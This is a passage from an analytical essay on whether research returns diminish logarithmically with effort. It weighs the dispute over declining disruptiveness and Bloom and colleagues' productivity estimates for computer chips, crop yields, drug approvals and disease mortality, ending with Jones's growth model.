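Park and colleagues also report that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant from year to year, even as total output grew. This result bears more directly on the logarithm. It matches Rescher's pattern without using his formula to classify which work is important.

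But Park and colleagues didn't fit that curve. They came closest in a regression that related the disruptiveness of new work to the stock of earlier papers or patents in the same field. When the stock was larger, new patents tended to be less disruptive, but new papers tended to be more disruptive. The result for papers is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that accumulated work makes disruption rarer, although the regression concerns average scores and not the number of highly disruptive papers.

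The index is also a poor measure of progress in general. Kohn and Sham's score shows that a paper can be very important without displacing earlier work. A field that has found the right foundations might make rapid progress with few disruptive papers, because researchers would keep citing those foundations.

### Missing references

The formula gives any cited paper with no references the maximum score of 1, because later papers can't cite references it doesn't have, so b and r are both zero. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this score in the original data. A bug in plotting software had hidden them from the published histograms. Removing them almost completely eliminated the decline for papers and substantially reduced it for patents.

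Holst and colleagues argued that most entries with no recorded references and a disruptiveness score of 1 were errors. They inspected 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did contain references. These entries became less common over time, so improved record-keeping could make disruptiveness appear to decline. When they shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number each paper made and received, average disruptiveness still declined.

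Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had inspected papers from a different database, SciSciNet, because the original one, Web of Science, isn't freely available. Of the 100 papers, 48 were also in Web of Science. It had recorded references for 45 of those, and the original study had excluded the other three. Park and colleagues also estimated that a fifth of the critics' matched sample wasn't research. That fifth included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which seldom cite anything. The reply answers the criticism of the paper data well, but it is weaker on patents, for which both sides used the same database.

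In their reply, Park and colleagues also dispute the shuffling test. Shuffling largely preserves r, so they expected the ordinary index to decline in both the real and the shuffled data. When they used a version without r, disruptiveness fell in the real data but stayed flat in the shuffled data.

Their main argument is that a decline remains even in the critics' own regression, which treats papers without references separately. The predicted score for papers in Web of Science fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which they equate to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. But in their original manuscript, the average score fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so the remaining decline is only about a sixth to a quarter as large. For patents, the remaining decline is 0.155, roughly half the original falls of 0.24 and 0.35. These comparisons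 are rough because the regression also adjusts for other changes in citation and authorship. Still, they suggest that both sides are partly right, because the index declined but by much less than the original averages implied. Statistical significance adds little evidence, since even a trivial difference would be significant among 22 million papers.

*Nature* published the critique and a reply together on 12 August 2026, almost three years after the critics submitted their objection. By then they had changed its title to the more cautious *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. The two sides still disagree about how much of the decline remains. Vincent Ginis, who led the critique, says in Vrije Universiteit Brussel's announcement that almost the entire decline disappears, but that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business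 school where Park works, reports that the remaining decline is large. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, the critics say that they reconstructed the original study's use of Web of Science and that their objection holds there too. Russell Funk, one of the original authors, says they did this improperly.

Missing references seem to cast less doubt on the finding that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed constant. Park and colleagues divided positive scores into four equal intervals and found roughly flat counts in three of them. A steady supply of records that wrongly list no references could produce a flat count in the top interval, but at least two of the flat intervals lie below 0.75, and a paper without references can't score that low.

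Longer reference lists are a more serious problem for those counts. As papers cite more earlier work, a later paper becomes more likely to share a source with them by chance, which lowers their scores. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), by Alexander Petersen and colleagues, makes this objection, and The Economist reports that their reanalysis found a possible increase in disruptiveness between 2005 and 2015. If scores drift downwards for this reason, the number of truly disruptive papers could grow while the number above a fixed threshold stays flat. Park and colleagues adjusted for the number of references in several ways and still found a decline in average scores.

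Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, list 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. The team includes all three people who wrote the disputed paper. Many of the studies share databases or versions of the index, so their findings are not independent. The more useful studies avoid citations, for example by analysing the text of patents or how often firms displace their competitors. Exceptions to the decline include rising disruptiveness in artificial intelligence research after 2014 and in fetal surgery.

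The inventory classifies these studies by whether disruptiveness rose or fell over time, which isn't enough to identify a returns curve. One entry comes closer, a study of 41 million papers from 1965 to 2020 in which Li and colleagues found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50 percent to under 20 percent, while the number of highly disruptive ones remained stable. Logarithmic returns would produce a stable yearly number if effort grew exponentially, but a weak power law would be hard to rule out. If effort grew by 5 percent a year and total disruptive output grew as effort to the power 0.1, the yearly number of highly disruptive papers would rise by only 0.5 percent a year, or about a third over the 55 years. That increase could easily be mistaken for stability when the definition of a disruptive paper is disputed.

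## What happened to research productivity in computer chips and crops?

Progress in chips and crops can be measured physically, for example in transistors per chip or bushels of grain per acre, so nobody has to judge which papers were important. Bloom and colleagues chose both cases partly because they could measure the results and the research behind them unusually well. The estimates below come from their 2017 working paper, and the chip and crop estimates are unchanged in the 2020 *American Economic Review* version.

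### From spending to researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the yearly percentage growth in output divided by the effective number of researchers. They tested an assumption made in many models of economic growth, that this ratio is constant and so a fixed number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate.

Bloom and colleagues count effective researchers by dividing spending by the wage of skilled workers, because pay rises over time. If a laboratory employs 100 people for 40 years while real wages double, its inflation-adjusted spending doubles even though no more people are working on the problem. Dividing by wages removes this increase. Money spent on equipment counts as the number of researchers it could have hired, and a researcher who earns half the average wage counts as half a researcher.

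When real wages rise, inflation-adjusted research spending grows faster than the number of effective researchers, so doubling spending produces less progress than doubling the number of effective researchers.

The wage series is the mean income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, so the series may understate how fast pay has risen for people of constant ability. Dividing research spending by a wage that grows too slowly would exaggerate the growth in research. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) tests this by adding one percentage point a year to wage growth. Research productivity in chips then falls by 5.8 percent a year instead of 6.8, or about 12-fold instead of 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Using GDP per person instead of the wage gives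 a fall of about 11-fold.

### Twenty-one doublings of density

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, so it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Yearly research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, which is about four doublings, so the number of transistors doubled about five times for each doubling of effort.

The research total covers 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. Most of these companies also do research unrelated to density, so Bloom and colleagues counted their research spending in several ways. In the narrow counts, they multiplied each firm's spending by the share of its patents that fell in the semiconductor class. For Intel, that share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. In the broad counts, they included all spending by specialised semiconductor firms and used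 patent shares only for conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. The last two columns of the table convert their results into doublings.

| Research counted | Rise in yearly effort, 1971–2014 | Doublings of effort | Doublings of density per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 3.0 | 7 |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and newer specialist firms at half weight | 11-fold | 3.5 | 6 |
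| Broad (main estimate) | 18-fold | 4.2 | 5 |
| Broad, with the same firms at half weight | 26-fold | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Intel alone, narrow | 347-fold | 8.4 | 2.5 |

The Intel figure is a poor guide to the field because Intel accounted for just 0.4 percent of semiconductor research spending in 1971. The 347-fold rise mostly reflects one company's growth from a very small start. Across the other rows, growth in effort varies by a factor of about three, but the number of density doublings per doubling of effort varies by a factor of only about 1.6. Large errors in the spending data therefore have only a limited effect on the estimated number of density doublings per doubling of effort.

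The study is much less informative about the shape of the curve, because Bloom and colleagues didn't measure how fast density grew in each period. They assumed that it grew by a constant 35 percent a year, since transistor counts form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart. Their figure for research productivity is therefore a constant divided by research effort, and it falls 18-fold because effort rises 18-fold, regardless of how fast density grew in any particular decade. They point out that a slowdown in Moore's law would only strengthen their finding that productivity fell. If effort kept growing steadily during such a slowdown, each doubling of effort would also bring fewer doublings of density than the one before, so returns would be worse than logarithmic even with progress counted in doublings.

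A version in the appendix uses measured output, replacing transistor counts with growth in the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't account for. It compares this growth with research from five years earlier. Research productivity fell by 4.6 percent a year between 1975 and 2011, or about fivefold, using the faster-growing wage series. The decline is considerably smaller than with a constant 35 percent growth rate, but it doesn't depend on that assumption.

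The logarithmic law concerns cumulative effort, so whether steady growth in density supports it also depends on how much research firms did before the data begin in 1971. If research had always grown at 6.8 percent a year, cumulative effort in 1971 would have equalled about 15 years of research at that year's level. It would then have risen 18-fold by 2014, just as yearly effort did. But the industry was still young in 1971. If it had grown faster before then and accumulated only five years' worth of research, cumulative effort would have risen about 53-fold by 2014, or nearly six doublings, and its growth would have slowed from 20 percent a year to 7 percent. In that case, a logarithmic law for doublings of density would predict that Moore's law slowed to about a third of its early pace.

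### How much of the research was about density?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that the 18-fold figure isn't robust. They show how four assumptions could reverse it:

- Counting only semiconductor research, as in the narrow estimate, reduces 18 to 8.
- If the number of other uses for semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors, has doubled, only half of that research still concerns chip density. This reduces 8 to 4.
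- If the typical researcher has fallen from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th, and so has a quarter as many ideas, the 4 becomes 1.
- If the firms have become old and bureaucratic enough to make research twice as hard, the 1 becomes a half.

Guzey and colleagues present this as hypothetical, and find it implausible that the number of researchers needed for each doubling stayed constant. Their evidence is strongest on the second assumption. The broad data for 2014 include about 102,000 effective researchers at Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, which design chips but pay other companies to make them. It is unclear how much those researchers did to shrink transistors. A letter from someone who had worked at two of the firms in the sample describes engineers developing image sensors, power supplies and radio chips, often with manufacturing processes where density hardly matters.

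However, narrowing the sample doesn't always reduce the estimate. When Bloom and colleagues halved the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that specialised in products such as memory chips, the narrow figure rose from 8 to 11. Presumably conglomerates did much of the early research, so giving them less weight lowered measured research effort more at the start of the period than at the end.

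The argument about talent is harder to assess. Bloom and colleagues hold that wages account for talent, because less talented researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies far less than ability. Steve Wozniak, who went on to design Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.22 times the average for male graduates. Guzey and colleagues imagine that Google hires away the ten geniuses behind all progress in chips, and that the industry replaces them with 1,000 ordinary researchers at a fifth of the pay. Spending rises 20-fold, and Bloom and colleagues' method shows a 20-fold fall in research productivity, although the problems have not become harder.

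The example is a good objection to the claim that ideas have become harder to find, but the industry's investors would still be getting a twentieth as much for their money. The same is true of bureaucracy. These losses count as diminishing returns to cumulative effort only if the field's own growth causes them, as when a larger field has to hire less able people. If Google simply outbid Intel, another field that reached the same size wouldn't necessarily suffer the same loss.

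Guzey and colleagues printed their critique with a reply from Bloom and colleagues, who asked whether anyone really believes that the number of constant-quality researchers working on Moore's law worldwide was the same in 1975 and 2005. This convincingly answers the suggestion that research productivity didn't fall at all, but it doesn't answer the separate adjustments, which affect how much it fell. With only the first two adjustments, effort rose fourfold, and each doubling of effort went with about ten doublings of density instead of five.

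*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from What's New Under the Sun, calculates how far the share of semiconductor research aimed at increasing chip density would have had to fall for research productivity to stay constant. If that share was 100 percent in 1970, it would have needed to fall to about 5 percent by 2015. The essay argues that so large a fall is hard to believe. That seems reasonable for the industry as a whole, although the corresponding share of Intel's patents did fall by about nine-tenths.

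Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) describes a study of patenting by all US firms over 45 years, which found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. The study covers every industry, so it can't overturn the estimate for chips. It also doesn't conflict with that estimate, because a firm could obtain more patents per researcher while needing more researchers for each doubling of chip density. Patent counts could show whether returns diminish only if each patent represented the same amount of progress.

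### Four crops

For crops, Bloom and colleagues measured output rather than assuming it. They took average American yields per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, smoothed them to reduce the effect of weather, and calculated the growth rate over the following five years. Their narrow measure of effort covers public and private research on cross-breeding and genetically modifying seeds. The broad measure adds research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides.

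The growth rate of yields varies here, so the fall in research productivity need not equal the rise in effort. The last column shows the change in that growth rate, which is the factor by which effort rose divided by the factor by which research productivity fell.

| Crop, 1969–2009 | Rise in effort, narrow | Fall in productivity, narrow | Rise in effort, broad | Fall in productivity, broad | Yield growth rate in 2009 relative to 1969 |
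|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23.0-fold | 52.2-fold | 5.3-fold | 12.0-fold | 0.4 |
| Soybeans | 23.4-fold | 18.7-fold | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold | 1.3 |
| Cotton | 10.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold | 2.8 |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | 11.7-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold | 0.5 |

The choice between the two measures matters more than it did for chips. Corn research doubled about 4.5 times on the narrow measure but only 2.4 times on the broad one, so the estimated gain per doubling is nearly twice as large on the broad measure. Cotton is the one case where productivity rose. Research effort on the broad measure increased by only 70 percent in 40 years, while yields were growing almost three times as fast at the end as at the start. That comparison depends heavily on two five-year periods, and a run of bad weather or pests around 1969 could account for some of the difference.

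### Bushels or percentages?

Guzey and colleagues object that yields of all four crops grew linearly, by a roughly constant number of bushels or pounds each year, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured growth in percentages. They illustrate the difference with invented figures for wheat. The yield is 100 bushels in 1970 and growing by 3 percent a year. The growth rate declines gradually to 2 percent by 2010, while the number of researchers stays constant. Measured in percentages, research productivity has fallen by a third. But because the yield is much higher by 2010, 2 percent growth adds 5.4 bushels a year, compared with 3 in 1970. Measured in bushels, productivity has risen by 80 percent.

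If yields did grow linearly while effort grew exponentially, then yields grew logarithmically with effort even when measured in bushels. Bushels also seem a better measure of the benefits than percentages, because an extra bushel feeds the same number of people whether the acre produced 50 or 150 before, while the same percentage gain feeds more people on a more productive acre.

The data give this mixed support. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, and at the average growth rate of 1.5 percent a year they would have risen about 1.8-fold between 1969 and 2009. If that growth had been linear, the percentage growth rate would have fallen to about 0.55 of its initial value. It fell to 0.4 of its initial value for corn and 0.5 for wheat, which is fairly close, but for soybeans and cotton it was higher at the end than at the start. A chart of the yields wouldn't show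 whether growth was linear or exponential, because a straight line and an exponential curve that both double in 55 years never differ by more than about 6 percent, and a bad harvest can easily cause a larger deviation.

But the conclusion that returns diminished depends far less on the unit for crops than for chips. The critics calculate that counting transistors instead of percentage gains turns the 18-fold fall in chip research productivity into a 64,000-fold rise, because the number of transistors grew more than a millionfold. Crop yields less than doubled between 1969 and 2009, so switching to bushels divides each fall in productivity by only about 1.8. For corn, the 52-fold fall becomes about 29-fold on the narrow count, and the 12-fold fall becomes about 7-fold on the broad one. Bloom and colleagues reply that linear growth only reinforces their point, because it shows that exponential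 growth is getting harder to achieve. The corn figures support the stronger claim that even a constant yearly gain in bushels took many more researchers.

If corn yield doubled along a straight line between 1960 and 2015, it rose by about 73 percent of its 1960 level during the 40 years in the table. Each doubling of effort then added about 16 percent of the 1960 yield on the narrow count of effort and 30 percent on the broad one. These are rough estimates of the constant in the logarithmic formula, and they use yearly effort instead of cumulative effort.

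Testing the formula properly also requires tracking research effort from year to year, and the crop data are weak on this. According to their appendix, Bloom and colleagues had sources on how private seed research was divided between crops for eight years between 1960 and 2001, and they interpolated linearly between those years. No direct data exist on how private crop-protection research divides between crops, so they averaged three related measures. For public research, they joined two series, one of which was only about 60 percent as large as the other in the year that both covered. The overall increase in effort for corn and soybeans is large enough that errors of this kind would not erase it, but the year-to-year path partly reflects the interpolation.

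Periods in which effort stopped growing would be especially useful for testing the logarithmic law, because progress should then slow if the law holds. What's New Under the Sun notes that research on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant for long periods while yields kept growing at a steady rate. If effort had been growing by 5 percent a year before it levelled off, the law implies that the yearly gain in bushels should have halved over the next 20 years. The steady growth in yields is mild evidence against the law, although the weather could hide a slowdown of this size.

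### Research that prevents losses

Some crop research has aims that yields don't capture. A pest-resistant crop may produce little more grain but save the farmer money on pesticide, and a drought-resistant variety shows its value only in dry years. What's New Under the Sun accepts this objection but doubts that the effect is large enough to explain the fall in measured research productivity. For research productivity in corn to have stayed constant, the share of research devoted to yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 percent.

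The TFP of agriculture as a whole is a partial check, because it also rises when research saves labour or chemicals. In the appendix's calculation with faster-growing wages, US agricultural research productivity fell by 2.7 percent a year between 1970 and 2007, or about 2.7-fold. Returns to research still diminished, but much less than for corn by either measure, so single crops may be a poor guide to the sector.

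Guzey and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that weeds and pests evolve resistance. If each herbicide works for ten years and researchers invent a new one every ten years, their work keeps yields from falling but never raises them. Comparing this year's yield with last year's misses this benefit, so the yield should instead be compared with what farmers would have had without the research.

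This can greatly change the estimated value of research in any one year, but it is less likely to explain the whole trend. Suppose corn yields grew at a steady 1.5 percent a year, and that in 1969 they would not have fallen without research. To account for the 5.3-fold rise in broad effort, research by 2009 would have had to contribute about 8 percent a year, which means yields would have had to be falling by more than 6 percent a year without it.

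Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, include this kind of loss in their criticism of the method. The two agricultural economists accept that research effort has grown considerably faster than productivity, but they object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the same year's researchers, as though research had its full effect at once and forever. In agriculture, research takes years to produce a new variety, farmers take more years to adopt it, and the variety eventually becomes obsolete. Two standard models spread the effects of a year's research over 35 and 50 years.

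The delay matters only if the growth rate of research effort changes. Corn research rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. If it had grown at the same rate in earlier decades, it would also have risen 23-fold between 1949 and 1989, so comparing yields with research from 20 years earlier would give the same decline in research productivity.

A more basic issue is that knowledge becomes obsolete. In the models Alston and Pardey describe, productivity is a power of a stock of knowledge, which research adds to and obsolescence reduces. If research spending stays constant, the stock eventually stops growing, and so does productivity. The ratio used by Bloom and colleagues would fall in such a model even if each unit of spending kept adding as much to the stock as it always had. The two sides therefore agree on much of the data but disagree about whether to call the pattern a decline in research productivity.

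These models still make returns logarithmic if progress means percentage improvements, because any power law does, but the quantity inside the logarithm changes. Many studies of industrial research assume that knowledge loses 15 percent of its value each year. In a field where effort has always grown by 5 percent a year, cumulative effort equals 20 years of research at the current level, but only five years' worth remains after depreciation. An extra year's worth of research would increase cumulative effort by 5 percent and the depreciated stock by 20 percent.

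As long as effort grows steadily, both quantities grow at the same rate, so we can't tell from the field's history which one drives progress. They differ most in a field where many researchers once worked but few do now. If cumulative effort is what matters, a newcomer to that field could expect to add little, but if most of the old knowledge has lost its value, the newcomer could expect to add a great deal.

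## What happened to research productivity in medicine?

The choice of unit complicates the results for chips, but it is much less of a problem in medicine, because a year of life is worth about as much to the person who gains it no matter how many years earlier research has saved. Bloom and colleagues therefore measure medical progress in new drugs and years of life, not in percentage growth. If effort grows exponentially while either of these arrives at a steady rate, total progress grows with the logarithm of cumulative effort.

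### New drugs

The usual measure of output is the number of "new molecular entities" that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each year. These are drugs whose active ingredients the agency has never approved before. Bloom and colleagues found little trend in the yearly number since 1970. Effective research, based on the spending that drug companies report to their US trade association, PhRMA, rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Approvals per effective researcher fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of their 1970 level by 2014.

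A ninefold rise over 44 years is about 5 percent a year, or a doubling every 14 years. Bloom and colleagues also give a rate of 6.0 percent, but that would have multiplied effort at least 13-fold. *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?* (Riccaboni 2012) reports that companies launched about 20 new drugs a year after 2005. At that pace, each doubling of effort would yield about 280 new drugs. This rough estimate assumes that spending had also grown by 5 percent a year before 1970.

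The recovery after 2007 is hard to fit with any smooth curve. Riccaboni found that launches declined from the mid-1990s to 2005, while 2014 and 2015 were among the years with the most approvals on record. Research productivity more than doubled from 2007 to 2014, so a study that stopped in 2007 would have found a much steeper decline than one that stopped in 2014. The size of the decline also depends on the wage series. With the faster-growing series that Bloom and colleagues also tried for chips, productivity fell by 2.5 percent a year, or about threefold between 1970 and 2015, instead of 3.5 percent a year.

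In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold after adjusting for inflation. They called this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. By 2010, companies were spending an average of $2.17 billion on each new drug, including the cost of failures, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. Research tools had meanwhile become far more efficient. Scannell points out in a later essay that DNA sequencing improved even faster than computer chips.

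If research productivity halved every nine years, it would fall 17-fold between 1970 and 2007, whereas Bloom and colleagues find an 11-fold fall. Their figure should be smaller, because they divide spending by wages, which have risen faster than prices.

Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes of the decline. The first is the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to improve on every effective old one, as if each new pop song had to be better than the Beatles' songs while the Beatles' records were free. The second is the "cautious regulator" problem, in which regulators tighten safety requirements after each failure and seldom relax them. The third is the tendency to "throw money at it", with companies adding staff and projects in the hope of beating their competitors. The fourth is a bias towards basic research and brute force, which comes from overconfidence that molecular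 biology and the mass screening of compounds will identify drugs that work in patients.

Only the Beatles problem links falling returns directly to what the field has already achieved. Even in that case, finding an effective compound may be easier than finding one that adds anything to existing treatments. Regulation and wasteful spending could reduce the number of drugs per dollar at any stage of a field's history. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the whole 80-fold fall to accumulated research, or to expect a similar fall in a field with no regulator.

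### Drug research since 2010

The spending figures behind these results are hard to check. PhRMA compiles its totals from its own members, and the best-known estimates of the cost of developing a drug use internal records from a select group of firms. Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024), in *Counting Clinical Trials*, argue that the case for declining productivity depends substantially on a rise in clinical trials, and that the recent rise is spurious. PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, labels as trials some papers that only discuss them, such as literature reviews.

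Durvasula and colleagues labelled about 3,000 abstracts by hand, used commercial language models to label many more, and then trained smaller models on those labels. This produced a census of roughly 150,000 papers that reported drug trials in humans between 2010 and 2022, with error rates below 5 percent. The yearly number of trials and the distribution of their quality, measured partly by citations, were stable. They also cite Sertkaya and colleagues (2024), who found that the costs of trials and of drug development overall stayed roughly constant between 2000 and 2018. These findings are difficult to reconcile with Eroom's law in the years that both studies cover.

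Approvals rose slightly between 2005 and 2021, mostly because of high numbers in 2020 and 2021. Durvasula and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out stable productivity since 2010. Their conclusion casts little doubt on the decline over the previous decades.

But if effort did stop growing, these years are a useful test of the logarithmic law. Suppose that research effort grew by 5 percent a year until 2010 and then stayed level. Cumulative effort would have equalled 20 years of research at the 2010 level by 2010, and 31 years by 2021. The law therefore predicts that yearly approvals should have fallen by about a third over that period, but they rose.

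The test isn't decisive, because drugs approved in 2021 came from research that began years earlier, when effort may still have been growing. Part of the predicted fall might not have appeared yet. Published trials also leave out laboratory work. Still, the result matches those for cotton and wheat, where progress continued at its old pace through long periods of level effort.

Another weakness of approval counts as a measure of output is that they treat every drug as equally important. According to Bloom and colleagues, only two or three of the drugs approved in a typical year become commercial successes. Sales are an imperfect guide to health benefits, but if a few drugs do most of the good, the total benefit could have risen much faster or slower than the number of approvals. Cotton-Barratt's model would also fit such a field poorly, because it assumes that no small group of discoveries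 accounts for most of the value.

### Life expectancy

Life expectancy measures what patients want from research more directly than a count of drugs does. American life expectancy at birth has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950, and life expectancy at 65 by about 0.9 years. Bloom and colleagues saw no slowdown in either series, but their data end in the early 2010s. US life expectancy stalled after 2014 and then fell by more than two years during the COVID-19 pandemic. Drug overdoses and COVID-19 explain much of this. Because life expectancy can change this much for other reasons, the stall and decline don't show that medical research became less productive.

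The American trend also looks less steady over a longer period. Life expectancy rose by about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century, twice the later rate. Bloom and colleagues defend the straight line by citing Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), who looked at female life expectancy in whichever country had the highest at the time. This record has risen by about 2.4 years per decade since 1840.

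That regularity is weak evidence about returns to research. In 1840 there was no pharmaceutical industry and very little effective medicine, so most of the early gain must have come from other sources, such as cleaner water and better food. Medical research then grew from almost nothing into a large industry, and the line may have stayed straight because research took over as other sources of progress ran out. Rising income could also explain the line. Bloom and colleagues observe that income has grown exponentially while life expectancy has risen linearly. Life expectancy would have followed the same straight line if it had depended only on the logarithm of income.

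Comparing diseases that received more research with diseases that received less can help separate the contribution of research. Lichtenberg (2018), in *The Impact of Biomedical Research on US Cancer Mortality*, does this for nearly all forms of cancer by relating the growth in publications about each form to the change in its death rate. In another study, Lichtenberg estimates that newer medical ideas may explain about 70 percent of the rise in five-year cancer survival between 1994 and 2008. These ideas appeared 12 to 24 years before the gains. He also estimates that the increase in the novelty of medical ideas reduced cancer deaths before age 80 by 38 percent.

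These estimates suggest that research caused much of the progress against cancer. They don't cover life expectancy as a whole, and they relate progress to the novelty of ideas rather than the amount of effort. A cancer that is becoming easier to treat may also attract more innovative research, in which case the comparison would overstate research's effect.

### Years of life saved from a disease

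Bloom and colleagues studied cancer, breast cancer and heart disease separately. They needed a way to convert a fall in one disease's death rate into years of life. In the simplest version, a person faces a constant yearly risk δ₁ of dying from the disease and δ₂ of dying from anything else. Remaining life expectancy is then LE = 1/(δ₁ + δ₂), and a small change in δ₁ raises it by

dLE = [δ₁/(δ₁ + δ₂)] × LE × (−dδ₁/δ₁).

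The first term is the share of deaths that the disease causes, and the last is the percentage fall in its death rate. Suppose the disease causes a quarter of deaths among people who have an average of 20 years left to live. A 2 percent fall in its death rate then adds 0.25 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.1 years per person, or 100 years of life per 1,000 people. When risks vary with age, the same three terms apply with a correction that is usually small.

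This measure has an upper limit, since even curing the disease entirely would add only 6.7 years per person in the example. Even if researchers keep making the same proportional progress, each further 2 percent cut saves fewer years than the last as the disease's share of deaths shrinks. Total returns to work on any single disease must therefore eventually grow more slowly than a logarithm, whatever happens to medicine in general.

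Research effort is harder to measure for diseases than for drugs, because few sources divide research spending by disease. Bloom and colleagues instead counted the papers that PubMed indexes under each disease, as a proxy for research effort. Their narrower measure includes only papers labelled as clinical trials. The last column of the table is the rise in effort divided by the fall in productivity, which gives the change in the number of years of life saved annually.

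| Disease | Rise in publications | Fall in productivity, by publications | Rise in trials | Fall in productivity, by trials | Yearly gain at the end relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold | 2.9 |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold | 0.7 |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold | 1.0 |

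Heart disease comes closest to the logarithmic pattern. The yearly gain fluctuated but was almost the same in 2011 as in 1968, while the number of publications doubled about 2.4 times and the number of trials doubled about 4.6 times. The gain per doubling is therefore about twice as large if effort is measured by publications rather than trials. Bloom and colleagues used the death rate among people aged 55 to 64, since much of the improvement came from people who never developed the disease. Some of those people had presumably stopped smoking or changed their diet, and research was only partly responsible for those changes.

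Cancer doesn't fit so well. Over the whole period, the yearly gain nearly tripled while publications rose 3.5-fold, which is close to linear returns. But the gain peaked at more than 100 years of life per 1,000 people around 1990, then fell to about 60 in the 2000s even though research kept growing. Research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then declined. In 1985, there were more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each paper reporting a cancer trial, compared with just over one in 2006. For breast cancer, the figure fell from around 16 to less than one. Returns can therefore look nearly constant or sharply diminishing, depending on whether the comparison starts in 1975 or 1985.

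Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas may become easier to find before they become harder. Cotton-Barratt doesn't expect logarithmic growth in the early stages of a field, but cancer research was not a new field in 1975. Accounting for a delay between research and treatment wouldn't remove the hump, because it appears in the years of life saved even before they are divided by research effort.

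Part of the hump may come from measuring cancer mortality by five-year survival. If a tumour will kill a patient at 70 whatever doctors do, a patient diagnosed at 67 dies within five years of diagnosis, but one diagnosed at 63 counts as a survivor without living any longer. Mammography and blood tests for prostate cancer spread in the 1980s and early 1990s, around the time when survival was improving fastest. Earlier diagnosis also saves some lives, so some of the apparent gain is real, but the peak around 1990 probably overstates the real gain.

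The measures of effort also have problems. Durvasula and colleagues report that PubMed labelled 19,937 papers as clinical trials in 2005 but only 7,518 in 2006, apparently because its indexers began using more specific labels. Research can't have fallen by more than half in a year, and the labelling change affects the last year of the cancer series, 2006. Total publications avoid this break, but Durvasula and colleagues found that a growing share of publications summarise earlier work, so the growth in the total probably exaggerates the growth in research.

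Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations on the assumption that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, so that doubling the research done in a year raises its effective quantity by only about 70 percent. With this adjustment, research productivity for cancer as a whole, measured by publications, rises by 0.4 percent a year instead of falling by 0.6 percent. Productivity still falls for breast cancer and heart disease, by 4.7 and 2.8 percent a year.

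## How do growth economists turn such data into a returns curve?

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones pointed out that American growth had not sped up, even though the country had been adding researchers for decades. This contradicted the standard growth models, which assumed constant research productivity. Bloom and colleagues, including Jones, repeated the comparison with later data. Between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, effective research effort rose 23-fold, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell by a little under half.

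Jones's solution was to let research get harder as technology improves:

(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β)I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research input at a given moment, and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of A. β determines how fast research productivity falls as A rises. λ determines how much a larger research input raises the growth rate at that moment. If λ = 1, doubling the input doubles the rate, and if λ is lower, some of the parallel work goes to waste. (The adjustment for duplicated work in the medical data corresponds to a λ of about 0.75.)

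The older models are the special case where β = 0 and λ = 1. When β is above zero, steady growth requires research input to keep rising. Economists call these models semi-endogenous, and Kortum's search model is one of them.

### From growth rates to cumulative effort

Multiplying both sides of Jones's equation by A^β gives A^(β−1) dA/dt = θI^λ. The left side is now the rate of change of A^β/β, so integrating from a starting date t₀ to a later date t gives

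A(t)^β − A(t₀)^β = βθ ∫ I^λ dt.

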